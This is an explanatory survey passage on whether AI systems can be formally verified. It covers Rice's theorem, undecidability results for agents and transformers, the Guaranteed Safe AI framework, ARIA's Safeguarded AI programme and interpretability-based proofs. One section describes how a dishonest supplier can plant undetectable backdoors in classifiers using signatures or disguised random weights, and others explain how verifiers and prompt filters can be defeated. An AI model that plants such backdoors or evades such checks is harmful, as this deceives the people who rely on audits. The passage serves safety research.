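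### Outputs that no program can check

Certifying outputs works best when a task has an exact test for success that costs much less than doing the task:

| Task | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a booking form | The form is complete and well formed | Whether it matches the patient's request |
| Drawing up a staff rota | Every shift has a nurse, and no nurse has two shifts at once | Whether the staff will find it fair |
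| Writing a function | It meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification is right |
| Proving a theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what people think it says |
| Giving medical advice | Each dose lies within a listed range | Whether the advice suits this patient |
| Talking to a frightened patient | No listed phrase appears | Nearly everything that matters |

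A hospital could let its chatbot answer questions about drug interactions only by copying entries from a database. A program could then certify that each answer matches the database. But a patient who asks about two medicines and forgets to mention a third could still receive a certified answer that is dangerous for them.

A certificate covers only the output that the checker has checked. If a model supplies a verified program with an explanation in English, the explanation could be false. A model that fails 99 times in 100 can still supply certified programs, because the checker rejects the failures. But even a thousand certified programs do not prove that the model will refuse to give out someone's private address. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme aims to extend such checks to systems that act in the world, where the checker would also need a model of the world that predicts the effects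 of each action.

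## Are guarantees for frontier models impossible or only out of reach?

Some researchers cite theorems to argue that nobody will ever be able to verify an advanced AI system, while others think that proofs are the only safe way to control one. The theorems are mostly correct, but they rule out a verifier that works for every program, every transformer or every dishonest supplier. A hospital that uses a chatbot needs a proof about that one chatbot, which the theorems don't rule out.

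### Rice's theorem and a finite chatbot

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about what programs compute. If some programs have a certain property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Here it is for the property "gives out Dr Osei's address on some input":

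1. Suppose an algorithm could decide this for every program.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program that runs M on w and then, if M ever stops, prints the address.
3. The new program gives out the address exactly if M stops on w.
4. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI and conclude that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a non-trivial alignment requirement. They recommend instead building the guarantee into the architecture from the start, and requiring that the model always stops after finitely many steps.

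A chatbot with a length limit always stops. Suppose it accepts prompts of up to 100 tokens and writes responses of up to 32, and the oracle always returns a verdict. A program could then go through every prompt and add up the probabilities of the responses that fail. So the question is decidable, but this method is impractical because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

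Trying all 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts is impossible, but a proof can still cover them all. For example, a few lines are enough to prove that the decoder that blocks every listed address never outputs one, whatever the prompt. Whether a property of the network itself has a short proof depends on the network and the property, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the same distinction for programs that screen a model's outputs. If the rule for what may pass is undecidable, no guard can let through exactly the permitted outputs. A sound guard, which blocks every forbidden output, is still possible, but under the theorem's assumptions it must also block infinitely many permitted ones. People can also still prove properties of particular systems, as they have for an operating-system kernel.

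### Agents that can run programs

A chatbot that can run programs on a computer is harder to treat as a finite object. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that safety becomes undecidable if the computer has no time limit. In its main example, an agent runs a harmless program on the user's input, waits for it to finish, and then runs a dangerous one. The agent is dangerous on exactly those inputs for which the harmless program stops, and for some such programs no algorithm can determine for every input whether they will stop. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't help if the list includes an interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

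They also show that every sound certification method misses some safe agent. The agent they construct spends each turn running the method on its own code, for one step longer than the turn before. If the method certified the agent, the agent would do something dangerous. A sound method therefore never certifies it, so it stays safe for ever. Nobody would build this agent except to defeat a verifier, but its existence means that a verifier's designer can't promise to certify every safe agent.

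Real agents have timeouts and limited memory. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety under such limits is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect these problems to have no fast general solution. The definition of danger also has to include a time limit. A definition that covers only a program's first million steps excludes a program that wastes a million steps before doing the same damage.

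If the hospital can limit what an agent's commands can reach, it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. If the operating system denies all of the agent's programs access to patient records, the records are safe even if some of those programs are dangerous. The restriction is sound but incomplete, because it also blocks useful programs that need the records. It has to cover all the hospital's agents together, because agents that are safe separately can be unsafe as a group.

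### How hard transformers are as a class

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders that read a text and return a single number. They asked how hard it is to decide whether any text makes a given encoder output 1. If 1 stands for a violation, this means deciding whether a counterexample exists.

Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder, whether it accepts any text when texts can be of any length. The proof uses a staircase of tiles, with one tile in the top row, two in the next and so on, and rules for which tiles may lie beside or below each other. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a staircase that follows them can start with a given tile and end with another given tile, because each row can represent a computer's memory at one step of a program. Sälzer and colleagues write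 the staircase row by row as a text and build a four-layer encoder that accepts the text only if every rule holds. Two layers work out each tile's row and column, another compares the tile with its neighbours, and the last collects the results. To find the tile below one in the fifth row, an attention head has to attend to the position exactly five places ahead.

To look ahead this precisely, the encoder needs position numbers that grow without limit and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens. Softmax always gives the other tokens some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for it. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) later proved undecidability for a very simple transformer with no information about word order. Such transformers can test polynomial equations about how often each token occurs. For example, one could accept a text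 only if the squared counts of a's and b's add up to the squared count of c's. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

Without the idealisations, the problem becomes decidable but stays hard:

| Transformers | Texts | Finding an accepted text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision unlimited, or growing with the length of the text | Any length | Undecidable |
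| The same | At most n tokens | NP-complete if cost is measured against n, NEXPTIME-complete if against the number of digits in n |
| Fixed number of bits per value | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed number of bits, with attention that can be limited to earlier or later tokens | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

The last row comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). For problems that are NEXPTIME-hard or EXPSPACE-complete, the worst-case running time provably grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The paper explains this by showing that a fairly small transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with its size, and that the shortest text it accepts can be about that long. For N = 7, this is more than 10³⁸ tokens. Changing the architecture may not help, since *The Computational Complexity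 of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for state space models.

A chatbot that accepts 100,000 tokens can't receive a counterexample of 10³⁸ tokens. With a realistic length limit, the problem is NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks, where tools still settle many practical cases. The hard cases in these proofs are transformers designed to simulate a computer, so the proofs don't show whether trained language models are anywhere near as hard.

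### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays a dishonest supplier to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a very slight change, for example to the last digits of the amount.

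One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The supplier adds a check to the classifier that reverses the decision if the last digits of the application are a valid signature of the rest. A bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions will never find one that triggers the check, because it would have to forge a signature. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent. But the bank might notice the added check if it can read the parameters.

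Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The supplier follows the standard training procedure exactly, but picks first-layer numbers that share a secret pattern while looking random. The bank could distinguish them from real random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe can't be solved quickly.

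Suppose a fast verifier certified 90% of honestly trained networks of this kind as robust around some input. It can't distinguish these networks from sabotaged ones, so it would also certify about 90% of the sabotaged ones. But every input to a sabotaged network has a nearby input with the opposite label, so all those certificates would be false. A fast and sound verifier must therefore return "inconclusive" for almost every network of this kind, including honestly trained ones that are robust.

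The argument doesn't show that any given model has a backdoor, and it doesn't extend to every way of training. Certified training produces networks whose robustness a fast verifier can prove for many images. A sabotaged copy would fail those proofs, so the sabotage would be detectable. Randomised smoothing also avoids the problem, because its proof already assumes the worst possible network. But a supplier who knows how much noise the bank adds can still design the backdoor for changes outside the certified radius. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could also supply the random numbers for training itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. They note that this doesn't help a client who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the training method.

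An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is in a much weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if training can learn the secret trigger rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For an easy rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and for a rule as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which access to the model's parameters doesn't provide.

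Prompt filters also have limits under cryptographic assumptions, because a filter with much less computing power than the model can miss harmful requests written in a code that only the model has the resources to break.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proofs are the only path to controllable AI more capable than people. They want hardware and software that come with proofs of safety, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Finding these proofs could be far too hard for human engineers, so AI systems would search for them and people would only have to trust the proof checker.

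*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls a drip in the hospital. The world model is that a patient's body removes between 10% and 30% of the drug in the blood each hour. The specification is that the blood never contains more than 10 mg. If it contains at most 10 mg now and the next hourly dose is at most 1 mg, then after that dose it contains at most

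0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 mg

So if a simple program blocks every dose above 1 mg, the amount always stays within the limit, whichever network controls the drip. The world model contains very little about the human body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* stresses that a world model need not be complete, and recommends erring on the side of caution where feasible.

Critics object that such a proof applies to the model, not the patient. A patient with failing kidneys might remove only 5% of the drug per hour. With a dose of 1 mg every hour, the amount would climb towards 20 mg, and the proof would still be valid. They say nobody can write an adequate world model for an effect such as disinformation, because it would have to predict how people will use and react to a text. Engineers also lack detailed enough data about the state of a human body to set the starting conditions for such a model. The critics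 add that drones and self-driving cars still have no proofs that they won't crash, although such proofs would be very valuable. They expect AI to help with finding proofs much sooner than with modelling biology or people.

Defenders of the programme reply that the critics overstate how hard the task is. They point out that a DNA synthesiser can refuse to make a list of known pathogens without a simulation of the human body. This is a fair answer for known pathogens, but it gives up the claim that the machine can't produce anything harmful, because a new virus that isn't on the list would pass. The proof for the drip is also limited. It is useful if doctors can measure how quickly each patient removes the drug, but there is no comparable measurement for how a reader will react to a text.

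The critics also ask how anyone could know that a deployed machine matches the one described in the proof. Tamper-evident hardware and proofs of inference address part of this problem, but someone still has to inspect the sensors and the pump.

### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. In early 2024, when Dalrymple was director, ARIA planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified program that checks the AI's actions.

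In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million meant for machine learning now funds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

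ARIA says it believes in the original vision as strongly as before, and that it changed course because of politics and the speed of AI progress. The change is therefore not evidence that gatekeepers can't work. But the programme's first tests will now be on software, where a specification can be exact, so they will reveal little about whether anyone can write a good enough model of a patient or a power grid. Ammann still lists power grids and clinical trials among the later goals. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

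*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own world models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct them as they go. So far this is mainly a research agenda.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Other researchers still want to prove properties of the network itself, using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network has learned. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that return the largest number in a list. They proved a lower limit on the transformers' accuracy over all possible lists.

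With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are about 16.8 million lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof. If the network attends to the largest number and copies it, a verifier can compute how strongly each number attracts attention and check that larger numbers always attract sufficiently more. Comparing pairs of numbers takes only 64², or 4,096, steps. But the check may fail for lists with close numbers, such as 41 and 40, even if the network gets them right. The verifier then has to count those lists as errors, so the proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the network actually has.

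Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. They also found an obstacle that will matter more for larger models. An explanation never matches the network exactly, and the many small differences have no structure that a short proof could use. If 100 differences each add or subtract 0.1, the proof has to assume that they all have the same sign and add up to 10, although for a typical input they mostly cancel and leave about 1.

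### Estimates without proof

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed replacing proof at this point with heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent unless someone finds a reason they are connected. If the 100 differences are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that they add up to 5 or more is about 3 in 10 million. Estimating this chance by random sampling would take millions of runs.

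The estimate can be badly wrong. If all 100 differences depend on one feature of the input, such as whether it contains a question mark, they could change sign together and add up to 10 half the time. A heuristic argument can be revised, so anyone who notices this connection can add it and improve the estimate. The hope is that the estimates will be well calibrated, so that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

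Wu and Hilton tested a related method on small language models. The method estimates how likely a rare output is by fitting a simple distribution to the network's internal values. It beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. No one has yet shown that heuristic arguments work for a frontier model.

If they did, a supplier could estimate risks that are too rare to show up in tests and too complicated to bound by proof. The hospital would still have to trust the supplier, because the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues consist of numbers that only look independent, and under their cryptographic assumptions no fast method can find the connection.
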